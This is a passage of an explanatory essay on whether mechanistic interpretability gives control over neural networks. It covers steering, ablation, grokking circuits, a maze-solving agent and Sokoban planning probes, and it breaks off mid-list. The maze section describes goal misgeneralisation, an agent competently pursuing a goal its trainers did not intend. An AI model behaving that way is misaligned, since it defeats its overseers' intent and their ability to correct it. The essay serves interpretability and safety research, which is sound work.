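# Does understanding a neural network's mechanism give control over it, or does control come without understanding?

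## What counts as understanding a network, and what counts as controlling it?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training process, rather than a programmer, determines those steps by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs are right. The trained network usually works without anyone knowing how. Interpretability is the field that studies a network's internals to try to find its mechanism, meaning the steps that lead from input to output. Many interpretability researchers also hope to use what they learn to change what a network does, and so make AI systems safer.

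Researchers have worked out mechanisms without gaining a usable way to change the behaviour, and they have changed behaviour by altering internals whose workings they could not describe. Some definitions of understanding obscure this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, such as more precise control. By that definition, a finding that helps with neither prediction nor any practical goal is not understanding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats understanding and control as separate, since researchers may identify a mechanism, confirm it by intervening on it, and still lack reliable control over the behaviour. Whether understanding gives control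 can be investigated only if the two are defined separately, as in this second usage.

### One pass through a network

Most of the networks in this debate are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer that produces text repeatedly predicts what comes next, given the text so far. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) uses the example of a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at the word "Aunt", where a good guess for the next word is "Sally".

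The transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every position in the text now has its own running list, the residual stream. The stream passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice:

*new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer*

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on the stream after the heads have added to it. Components only add to the stream, so its final value is the original token vector plus every component's output. This lets researchers ask how much each component contributed.

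An attention head moves information between positions in the text, computing how strongly each position should draw on earlier ones and what to copy from them. In the Aunt Sally case, two heads can produce the prediction "Sally". A head in an early layer copies to each position information about the token just before it, so the position of "Sally" records that "Aunt" preceded it. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, works at the final "Aunt". It finds the position that records a preceding "Aunt" and copies "Sally" from there. Together the two heads form a circuit, a set of connected components that carry out one computation. As Barez and colleagues recount, such a pair is enough to produce this behaviour in a small two-layer network made only of attention heads. The mechanism is more complicated in larger networks.

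An MLP layer processes each position separately. It expands the stream into a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each, and maps the result back to the original size. Each entry in the long list is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. "Activation" also refers to any other intermediate number, or list of numbers, that the network computes. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into a score for every possible next token, and "Sally" should score highest.

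An image-processing network has another unit, the channel, which is the grid of activations the network produces by sliding one small learned detector across the whole picture.

A neuron often has no single meaning and may respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that attention heads and parameters also often fail to match any one function. Researchers therefore also look for directions, which are patterns across many activations that may stand for a concept. One tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

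Four techniques for interfering with a network come up constantly. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero, to see what changes. If "Sally" loses its lead when the induction head goes, the head mattered. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. A researcher might run a second text about Aunt Rosa, copy one head's output from that run into the Aunt Sally run, and check whether the answer becomes "Rosa". A common score is the share of the gap that the copy closes:

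*(patched result − original result) ÷ (donor result − original result)*

A score near 0 means that copying the activation had little effect, and a score near 1 means that it produced nearly the full effect. Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. The new stream equals the old one plus *α* × *v*, where *v* is the steering vector and *α* sets the strength. Researchers often compute *v* by contrasting two sets of prompts. Weight editing makes a small, permanent change to the parameters to alter one fact or behaviour.

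Researchers use ablation and patching mostly to test ideas about a network, and steering and weight editing mostly to change its behaviour. These uses overlap, because with all four methods researchers alter numbers inside the network and then look at the output.

### Grades of understanding

The least a researcher can know is **location**, meaning where in the network a piece of information sits. The easiest evidence to get comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. If a probe can read "the name is Sally" at the last position after layer five, the information is there, but the network may not use it. As Barez and colleagues point out, the information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later layer drawing on it. Patching gives better evidence of location because it shows which places affect the output. Causal tracing, a method related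 to patching that searches for where a model stores a fact, also gives evidence of location.

**Representation** is knowledge of what a component or direction stands for. Barez and colleagues set two tests for a proposed feature for a concept. Its activation must predict the presence of the concept, and turning it up or down must change the related behaviour. A feature that passes both tests may still be one of several for the same concept. For example, a direction that makes a chatbot refuse more or fewer requests may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

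Knowing the **algorithm** means knowing how the parts work together, as in the story of the two heads. *Mechanistic?* (2024) reports a strict definition under which only this counts as mechanistic interpretability, because an explanation must give the complete causal pathway from inputs to outputs through the representations in between. Researchers try to find the algorithm by splitting the network into parts, guessing what each part does and testing the guess. The two most important tests are ablating the proposed circuit, which should destroy the behaviour, and ablating everything else, which should leave it intact. Real circuits seldom pass both cleanly, because large networks tend to have redundant pathways to the same output.

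### Grades of control

Control also comes in degrees, which Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They built a steering vector for each of 67 behaviours, including concision, thoroughness and refusal, in three open-weight language models. Another language model then scored the steered outputs for all 67 behaviours on a four-point scale.

The minimum is an **effect**, meaning that the intervention shifts the output in the intended direction. The vectors, which were made with a standard recipe, failed to do this for 15 of the 67 behaviours in two of the models and for 20 in the third.

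**Specificity** means shifting the target output without unintended changes elsewhere, called off-target effects. Barez and colleagues measure it as the share of an intervention's total effect that falls on the target. If removing a component moves the target behaviour by six points and three other behaviours by two points each, the intervention's specificity is 6 ÷ 12, or one half. Steering often has off-target effects. Ong and colleagues found significant side effects in 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs of behaviours they tested, or roughly 22 to 33 for each behaviour steered. The typical side effect was small, at 0.20 to 0.25 points, but random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007. Some side effects were also asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The three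 models tested are small by current standards (4 to 12 billion parameters), so the rates in frontier systems could differ.

An intervention **generalises** if its effect carries over to inputs it wasn't tuned on. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which the same steering strength was too strong for some inputs and too weak for others. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues include two related criteria in their checklist for useful interpretability work. The effect should hold across variations in the setting, and it should leave other capabilities intact.

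**Prediction** means knowing what an intervention will do before trying it, and is in some ways the most demanding criterion. Ong and colleagues used only runs of the unsteered model to forecast whether steering would strengthen or weaken another behaviour, and were right in 68 to 78 per cent of the cases that their method flagged. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) attempts something similar for SAE features. Its premise is that a small push of strength *α* along a direction *d* changes another feature by about *α* times that feature's sensitivity to movement along *d*. Directions with many close neighbours should therefore disturb more features.

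These grades don't build on one another in a fixed order. A steering vector with thirty side effects has poor specificity, yet its user may be able to predict many of them. Prediction also doesn't require knowing the network's algorithm. Ong and colleagues made their forecasts using probes and a learned map of how a change at one layer affects a later one, without working out a circuit.

Success at any grade also doesn't show how the intervention works. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, distinguish edits that shift the answer directly, edits that alter later computation in some way, and edits that replace a value the network then computes from. To show that an edit is of the third kind, an experimenter writes a false intermediate value into the network, varies the next operation, and checks that the result follows from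 the false value each time.

The question of whether understanding gives control is twelve questions, one for each pairing, because there are three grades of one and four of the other. One is whether knowing where a fact is stored lets us edit it without off-target effects. Another is whether knowing the algorithm lets us predict the network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the other. Some of the disagreement in the field probably comes from people having different pairings in mind.

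For rough sorting, understanding and control can each be treated as a yes-or-no question, and everyday life has examples of all four combinations. A cyclist who can see how the brake pads grip the rim both understands the brakes and controls them. Astronomers understand solar eclipses but cannot delay one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives an example of control without understanding: a randomised trial can show that a drug brings about recovery without showing how it acts in the body. Both are missing when a car has a rattle that no mechanic can explain or stop.

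### Woodward's account of explanation

The philosopher James Woodward gives a reason to doubt that understanding and control are separate, even though the eclipse and the drug suggest they are. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) argues that to explain something is to show how it would have been different if its conditions had been different. For example, the standard derivation of the electric field around a long charged wire gives the field strength as *E* = *λ* ÷ (2π*ε*₀*r*), where *λ* is the charge per unit length, *r* the distance from the wire and *ε*₀ a constant. The derivation explains the field because it shows that doubling the charge would double the field, doubling the distance would halve it, and replacing a copper wire with an iron one would leave it unchanged.

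A barometer reading fails this test. It falls before a storm and so predicts one, but moving the needle by hand neither causes nor prevents a storm, so the reading does not explain it. A probe can likewise predict what a network will do without explaining why.

The result of an intervention is what counts. Woodward defines an intervention on *X*, made to learn whether *X* causes *Y*, as a change to *X* that affects *Y* only through *X* and is not correlated with other causes of *Y*. No human has to carry it out, and it may even be physically impossible. Astronomers can therefore explain an eclipse even though they cannot move the Moon, because they know what would happen if its orbit were different.

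If Woodward is right, some link between understanding and control holds by definition, because anyone who can explain why a network outputs "Sally" knows of some change that would have made it output something else. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) applies this reasoning to neural networks and concludes that mechanistic explanations reveal opportunities for control that descriptions do not. Control also brings some understanding. If a steering vector reliably makes a chatbot terser, and more so at higher strengths, its user can answer a few questions about what would happen if things were different, which on Woodward's account amounts to a limited explanation.

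Carl Craver and other philosophers who study mechanisms would not count it as a mechanistic explanation, because the drug trial correctly relates input to output but leaves out the parts and steps that make up a mechanism. The opposite objection is that Woodward's test always favours more detail, because lower-level accounts answer more what-if questions. Someone with all of a neural network's parameters can answer any such question by running the network with the change made, but this doesn't give them any understanding of it. *Mechanistic?* supplies the natural reply, that an explanation needs a simpler causal model that stays faithful to the full one. That seems right, though it adds a requirement to Woodward's test.

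The definition guarantees only that some change would make some difference. Experiments are needed to find out whether anyone can make that change without side effects. Researchers with access to a network can set any activation they like, which biologists can't do, but changing activations along one direction may also change other features that share them, so the intervention would not affect the intended concept alone.

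Experiments are also needed to find the range over which an explanation holds. Woodward calls a relationship invariant over the range of interventions under which it continues to hold, and that range can be narrow. For example, the force of a spring grows in proportion to the stretch until the spring breaks. Similarly, Ong and colleagues had to find, for each behaviour, the range of steering strengths within which the model still produced sound text, and the ranges varied substantially between models. An explanation that is correct for one set of prompts may also fail on another.

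The definition also leaves open whether intervening on the cause that an explanation identifies is a good way to control the network. The cause may be real but contribute little compared with the redundant pathways around it. When researchers gain control after working out a mechanism, they still have to show that they needed to understand it, since trial and error might have found the same intervention sooner.

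## What could researchers do once they had worked out how a small network does arithmetic?

Researchers have come closest to knowing a network's complete algorithm in small networks trained on arithmetic. These networks have only a few layers, every question has an exact answer, and researchers can sometimes test every possible input. If understanding ever gives control over a network, it should do so for these.

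### Grokking and the circle algorithm

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, starting again from 0 at a fixed number *p*. With *p* = 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tasks like this. The networks soon got every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones, which usually means a network has memorised its data. In some cases, when training continued far past this point, accuracy on new examples rose to perfect. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation grokking.

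Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 possible pairs. It fitted those pairs quickly, and after roughly 10,000 passes through the training data its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. The algorithm they found treats numbers as points on a circle:

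1. The network turns each input *a* into the cosine and sine of the angle 2π*ka*/*p*. The whole number *k* is a frequency: as *a* runs from 0 to *p* − 1, the point goes round the circle *k* times. The network does this for a few values of *k*.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine the two inputs using the identities cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. This gives the point for *a* + *b*. A full turn changes nothing on a circle, so the "modular" part takes care of itself.
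3. The last part of the network gives each candidate answer *c* a score, the sum over the frequencies of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*). A cosine is largest at zero, so the correct *c* wins.

Take *p* = 7, *a* = 5, *b* = 4 and *k* = 1. The cosine and sine are (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4. The identities turn these into (−0.22, 0.97), which is the point for 2. The scores for all seven candidates, with one frequency and then with two, are:

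| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer scores 0.38 higher than its neighbours with one frequency and 1.60 higher with two. Extra frequencies matter more when *p* is 113. At frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 and the correct one scores 1, but at frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The main network in the study used five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, each used three or four, with different values.

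### Testing the algorithm and tracking its growth

Nanda and colleagues tested this account with the two usual ablations. In one they removed the key frequencies from the network's output, and in the other they removed everything else. They measured the effect on the loss, a measure of error that also penalises unsure answers. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7. Without the key frequencies, the main network's performance fell to chance, and in the four other networks the loss rose from about 0.0000002 to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than guessing. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the main network's loss by 70 per cent, because the rest of the output had only been adding noise.

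They then ran both removals on copies of the network saved earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers without using the key frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the loss measured with only the key frequencies began to fall, while the training loss measured without them rose. Ordinary training and test loss barely moved during this time, so they didn't show that the circuit was gradually forming. Grokking, the sudden jump in test performance, came only after that, as weight decay (a pressure in training towards smaller parameters) removed the memorised answers.

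This improves prediction, but only to a limited extent. The measures rely on frequencies that researchers read from the finished network, and Barez and colleagues note that people typically derive such measures at the end of training and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues suggest avoiding this by testing all 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest effect. They still could not predict when the jump would come.

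Theories of training have given researchers more control over grokking than knowing the algorithm has. Barez and colleagues describe a theory by Varma and colleagues (2023) that explains grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. It correctly predicted that a network can lose its ability to generalise if training continues on too little data, and that it can generalise late but only partly. Liu and colleagues (2023) could cause or prevent grokking by changing the size of the initial parameters. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) adds that frequencies compete within each neuron, and that their initial strength and alignment determine which one dominates. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), however, uses the circle algorithm to design networks with less room for memorising, and reports that they learn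 modular addition faster.

### Disputes about the middle step

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that Nanda and colleagues described what enters and leaves the MLP layer, but not how its neurons turn the two separate points into the point for *a* + *b*. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues had reported that some transformers use a different method, which they named the "pizza", as opposed to the "clock" of the original study. A pizza network averages the two points, and its MLP layer then turns the average into the point for the sum. When the two points lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average falls near the centre and the signal at that frequency is weak. Yip and colleagues explained the MLP step in these networks as numerical integration, in which each neuron contributes one thin rectangle under a curve and the area under the curve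 is the cosine that the network needs.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, doubt that there are two methods. They examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, including a supposed clock, and found the same flat disc of activations in both kinds. They conclude that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both methods as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers.

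This dispute doesn't undermine the ablation results, because all sides agree that the network works with a few frequencies and scores candidates with cosines. Nanda and colleagues needed only that part of the algorithm to predict the effect of removing a frequency, so they could make the prediction even if they were wrong about step 2.

Knowing the algorithm isn't enough to predict how well a network will withstand damage or how quickly it will adapt to a new task. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with a layer of 256 neurons and found the same circle-based computation under every training rule that led to grokking. Under a standard rule, the circuit used the equivalent of about 154 neurons. When they evened out the size of the learning signal that each neuron received, it used about 254, and test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6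 per cent. The spread-out circuits held up better when neurons were deleted at random, while the compact ones adapted to subtraction about twice as fast.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) extends the circle idea to modular multiplication, where earlier work had found no clear pattern of frequencies. When *p* is prime, every number except 0 is a power of a single base, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Once a network has the exponents, it can add them on a circle as before.

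### Predicting which sums a network gets wrong

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studies ordinary addition in a one-layer transformer with three attention heads. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it must settle the leading digits first, unlike a person adding on paper. Quirke and Barez reconstructed a procedure for each digit by looking at where the heads attend and ablating them one at a time. One head adds the two digits in the column and ignores carries. Another checks whether the next column to the right makes a carry, or sums to exactly 9 and so would pass one along. The third checks the column after that for a carry. The MLP layer then combines the three results, probably by looking them up in a memorised table, though they did not test this.

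The procedure checks only two columns to the right, so it should miss a carry that starts further away. In 45 + 55, the hundreds digit depends on the tens and units, which are both within range. In 445 + 555, the thousands digit depends on a carry that starts in the units and passes through the tens and hundreds. The procedure stops at the tens, finds no carry there and writes 0 instead of 1. The model did handle sums of the first kind and was unreliable on the second.

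Quirke and Barez say that their analysis predicted this failure. It is unclear how much that prediction depended on understanding the model's mechanism. Part of the analysis was a general account of what any correct method of addition must do, and long chains of carries were already the hardest case in that account. A tester who knew school arithmetic could have tried 445 + 555 without looking inside the model. The reconstruction of the mechanism may also be wrong in detail. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that the one-layer model answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. Following the published procedure step by step gives 0001, which has the model's error in the thousands digit but not its error in the hundreds digit.

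Quirke and colleagues then fixed the problem by training new models. They added many more sums with long carries to the training data, which sped up training but did not lower the loss by itself. Extra heads in a single layer did not help either. The smallest design that worked had two layers with three heads each. Of the 46 models in the study, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. The researchers needed only the sums that early models got wrong to guide the fix, and worked out the new models' algorithm afterwards.

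### Proving how accurate a network is

Knowing a network's mechanism can also shorten a mathematical proof about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer's single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it, so the largest usually gets most of the weight, and the head copies it to the output.

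Without knowing the mechanism, researchers have to run a network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, to guarantee its accuracy. This proof takes around 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent. A second proof uses the network's division into separate paths to show that checking far fewer inputs is enough. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.31 per cent on average. Proofs that use the whole mechanism take only about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guarantees only about 70 per cent.

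The guarantee weakens because the explanation is only approximately true. The parts of the network it leaves out have small effects, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst way, and these worst-case errors compound from one component to the next. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors stay small in practice, which would be a serious obstacle in larger networks.

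Their networks also had no MLP layers. Yip and colleagues then used their integration account to bound the error of an MLP layer without running it on every input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verification software to find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model across a region of inputs. Such proofs are the strictest form of prediction, but they don't change what a network does.

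### Changing the network, and whether anyone needed to

Most of these networks do only one thing, so researchers cannot use them to test whether an intervention would affect other skills. Quirke and colleagues, however, trained models on both addition and subtraction. One model included 48 components copied from an addition model. After further training, it used 42 of these for addition and 40 for subtractions with a positive answer, so damage to one skill would probably damage the other. The researchers also tried to make the model add when it was given a subtraction. When they patched in the whole internal state that selects the operation, the model's answer changed to the correct addition digit 96 per cent of the time. Changing that state along any single direction never worked. This was one model from one training run, but the researchers knew much of its algorithm and the simplest kind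 of steering still failed.

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, made the most direct use of an algorithm to change a network. Swaroop trained networks with 256 neurons to add modulo 97 and gave them wrong answers for 30 per cent of the training examples. The networks scored 0.40 per cent on new pairs, below the 1 per cent expected from guessing. But many neurons' weights still rose and fell in rough waves, and the timings of these waves were related as the circle algorithm requires. Swaroop read off each neuron's frequency and timing, replaced its weights with clean waves, and raised accuracy to 95.8 per cent. The same treatment of random weights gave only chance accuracy, so the repair relied on something the networks had learned.

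The repair works with several common choices of the non-linear function inside the neurons, but with one called tanh it cut networks' scores from 99.6 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The waves in tanh networks follow a slightly different rule.

Swaroop also built networks from scratch, choosing the timings at random and setting the output weights to match. With 256 neurons, these scored 98.5 per cent, better than the repaired networks. Anyone who understood the algorithm well enough to repair a trained network could therefore have built one without training, and a single line of ordinary code does modular addition perfectly. Swaroop could clean up the weights because the ideal weights were known in advance. Nobody can write down the ideal weights for holding a conversation, or even for most game-playing agents, so this kind of repair isn't possible there.

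## How much control did partial understanding give over maze-solving and puzzle-solving agents?

A game-playing agent repeatedly observes the state of the game and picks a move. Researchers train such agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards success and adjusts the network to make rewarded moves more likely. Unlike a network that adds numbers, an agent can be skilful and still pursue the wrong goal. Researchers understand only parts of how these agents choose their moves, and this has given them partial control.

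### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained it by rewarding it each time the mouse reached the cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters, and its only input is a picture of the maze. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and during training the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent moves competently but towards something its trainers did not intend.

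Mini and colleagues first tried to predict the mouse's choice without looking inside the network. They ran the network on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. Three distances predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese".

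Brown and Young (2026) took this approach further in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 agents to seek objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes, many of them first on one object and then on another. Their method used only an agent's training history to predict which of two objects it would choose in new mazes. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. Since researchers can predict this much without looking inside the network, studying its internals has to offer something more, such as a way to change the agent's choice.

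### Redirecting the mouse by hand

A layer about halfway through the maze network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 with high values wherever the cheese was. They tested these 11 by replacing their activations with those from a second maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse mainly through the cheese's location, but they seem to carry some other information too.

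The researchers then set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position matching a square they had chosen, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often walked to that square and ignored the real cheese. They had picked the value 5.5 by trial on one maze.

To measure how well this worked, they took the probability of each correct move on the direct route to the chosen square and calculated the geometric mean:

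*score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)*

For a route of three moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the score is the cube root of 0.243, or about 0.62. In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These are not success rates, because a mouse with a 0.65 chance of the right move at every step would complete a ten-step route without a wrong or wasted move only about 1 per cent of the time. The score also varied widely between squares, since the edit worked best near the mouse's usual route to the top-right corner and got worse further away.

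Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other, undiscovered ways of tracking the cheese. They knew where some of the relevant information was and what it represented, but not how later layers turned it into a move. This partial knowledge let them redirect the mouse often but not reliably. The mouse sometimes ignored the marked square, as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

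### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team also steered the mouse with whole-layer vectors, a method that researchers later used widely on language models. They ran the network at the start of a maze with the cheese present, ran it again with the cheese removed, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. They then subtracted this "cheese vector" at every step. On the starting square, the result is trivial:

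*activations with cheese − (activations with cheese − activations without cheese) = activations without cheese*

Once the mouse moves, its activations change and the terms no longer cancel exactly. Even so, across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's moves incoherent, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the network. Adding the cheese vector, however, did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese.

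The team computed the "top-right vector" from a similar comparison. They altered a maze so that its open squares reached further into the top-right corner, then subtracted the original maze's activations from the altered maze's. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, often in other mazes too, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

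If these vectors measured how much the mouse wanted something, adding and subtracting them would have opposite effects. Each vector works only when added or only when subtracted, so that account is wrong or at least incomplete. The team could steer the mouse with the vectors, but they had no theory that predicted whether to add or subtract each one, and found out by trying both.

The mouse sometimes passes up the cheese for the corner, which is not what its trainers wanted. The obvious ways to fix this are to add the cheese vector or subtract the top-right vector, but neither has any effect. The researchers could make the mouse ignore the cheese or go to the corner more often, but they could not use these vectors to make it behave as its trainers had intended.

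One possible explanation is that subtracting the cheese vector removes information about the cheese that later layers use. Adding the vector would then do nothing, because that information is already present. This fits the finding that a cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first. In several mazes, subtracting the vector also made the mouse behave just as it did with no cheese present. But in a few mazes it did not, and in a related network, trained with the cheese in a 6 × 6 block, adding the vector increased cheese-seeking in at least one maze.

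The cheese vector was the first idea the team tried. They noticed channel 55 while looking through the channels that the vector affected, and then edited it by hand. So an intervention they could not explain led them to a partial explanation, which gave them a more precise intervention. Editing the channel let them choose where to send the mouse, while the vector had only let them make it ignore the cheese.

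### Did the edits change the mouse's goal or its beliefs?

The team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A critic replied that it looked more like a belief about where the cheese is, because moving the cheese should change the mouse's beliefs but not its goal.

The answer matters for control because steering an agent through false beliefs requires someone to supply a new false belief in each situation and know how the agent will react. That is easy with a mouse that walks straight to its target. The critic argued that a more capable agent with complicated plans could react in ways nobody could foresee. A change to its values, however, might carry over to new situations. The team agreed that editing beliefs would not give control over such agents, and said their main interest was how networks form goals.

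They still defended the word "motivation", by which they meant whatever parts of the network pull the mouse towards a place that normally holds cheese. Any motivation must eventually break down into simple computations, none of which looks like a motivation by itself. They also thought that different cheese-tracking channels encouraged the mouse to seek cheese under slightly different conditions, which a plain record of the cheese's location would not do.

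Another reader explained the top-right vector in terms of the mouse's beliefs. In this account, the mouse values both cheese and going up and to the right. The vector comes from a maze with an open route further into the top-right corner, so adding it may make the network represent such a route where there is none. This would also explain why subtracting the vector does little, since most mazes have no such route to remove.

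The evidence seems to favour the view that the edits change the mouse's beliefs. Subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as hiding the cheese, but it only works for cheese near one location. The hand-made edit also passes a rough version of the test by Shih and colleagues for whether a network computes from an edited value. When the walls are changed, the mouse often still finds its way to the marked square, so the later layers appear to use the edited value as a location. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* found that a high total in another channel, 121, almost guarantees that the cheese is upwards in mazes like those used in training, but not in others. Some of the mouse's apparent preference for the corner might therefore come from tracking the cheese less well in unfamiliar mazes.

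This mouse can't show whether an edit changed its belief about where the cheese is or its goal, because it only uses the cheese's location to go there. An agent that sometimes had reason to avoid cheese would be a better test. While it was avoiding cheese, changing its belief would make it avoid a different square, whereas changing its goal would make it approach the cheese.

### Reading and changing plans in Sokoban

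In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them. One bad push can make a level unsolvable, so planning matters more than in a maze. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network with 1.29 million parameters on 10 × 10 levels with four boxes. The network is recurrent, so it carries activations from one move to the next and can use them to store a plan.

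The researchers trained probes to read parts of the plan from these activations. They then changed the activations so that a probe would read something different, and checked whether the agent's move changed to match.

| What the probe reads | Reading accuracy (F1, out of 100) | Successful edits, average | Successful edits, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box's next push | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
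| Direction the agent will take | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

F1 measures accuracy, counting both misses and false alarms. The best case counts an edit as a success if any of the alternatives worked, such as any of the three other directions for a box. A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether anyone can use it to change the agent's plan. The probe for box pushes could read at least 90 per cent of them 50 moves ahead, and editing what it read often changed the push. The probe for the next box was also fairly accurate, but editing what it read almost never worked.

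Even successful edits tended not to last. When the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it. They suspect this happened because they had edited only one square, while activations elsewhere still encoded the old plan.

A much simpler way to improve the agent's play needed no knowledge of its plans. Guez and colleagues, who designed the network, had found that it solved more levels if they showed it the opening position for extra rounds before letting it move. Six extra rounds raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that this helps because the plan becomes longer and more accurate during the extra rounds. They also suggested that the agent sometimes walks in circles early in a level to gain time for planning. When they gave it six extra rounds at the start, about 75 per cent of this circling disappeared.

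### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found plans in this type of agent and showed that they affect its moves. It compared the planning to a search that runs from both ends at once. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how this search happens. They inspected all 96 channels in which the network stores information between moves, and found that 59 held parts of the plan. In the simplest of these "path channels", a high value on a square means that a box there will go in one particular direction. The network builds a plan in four steps:

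1. It marks the beginnings of possible routes next to the boxes and targets.
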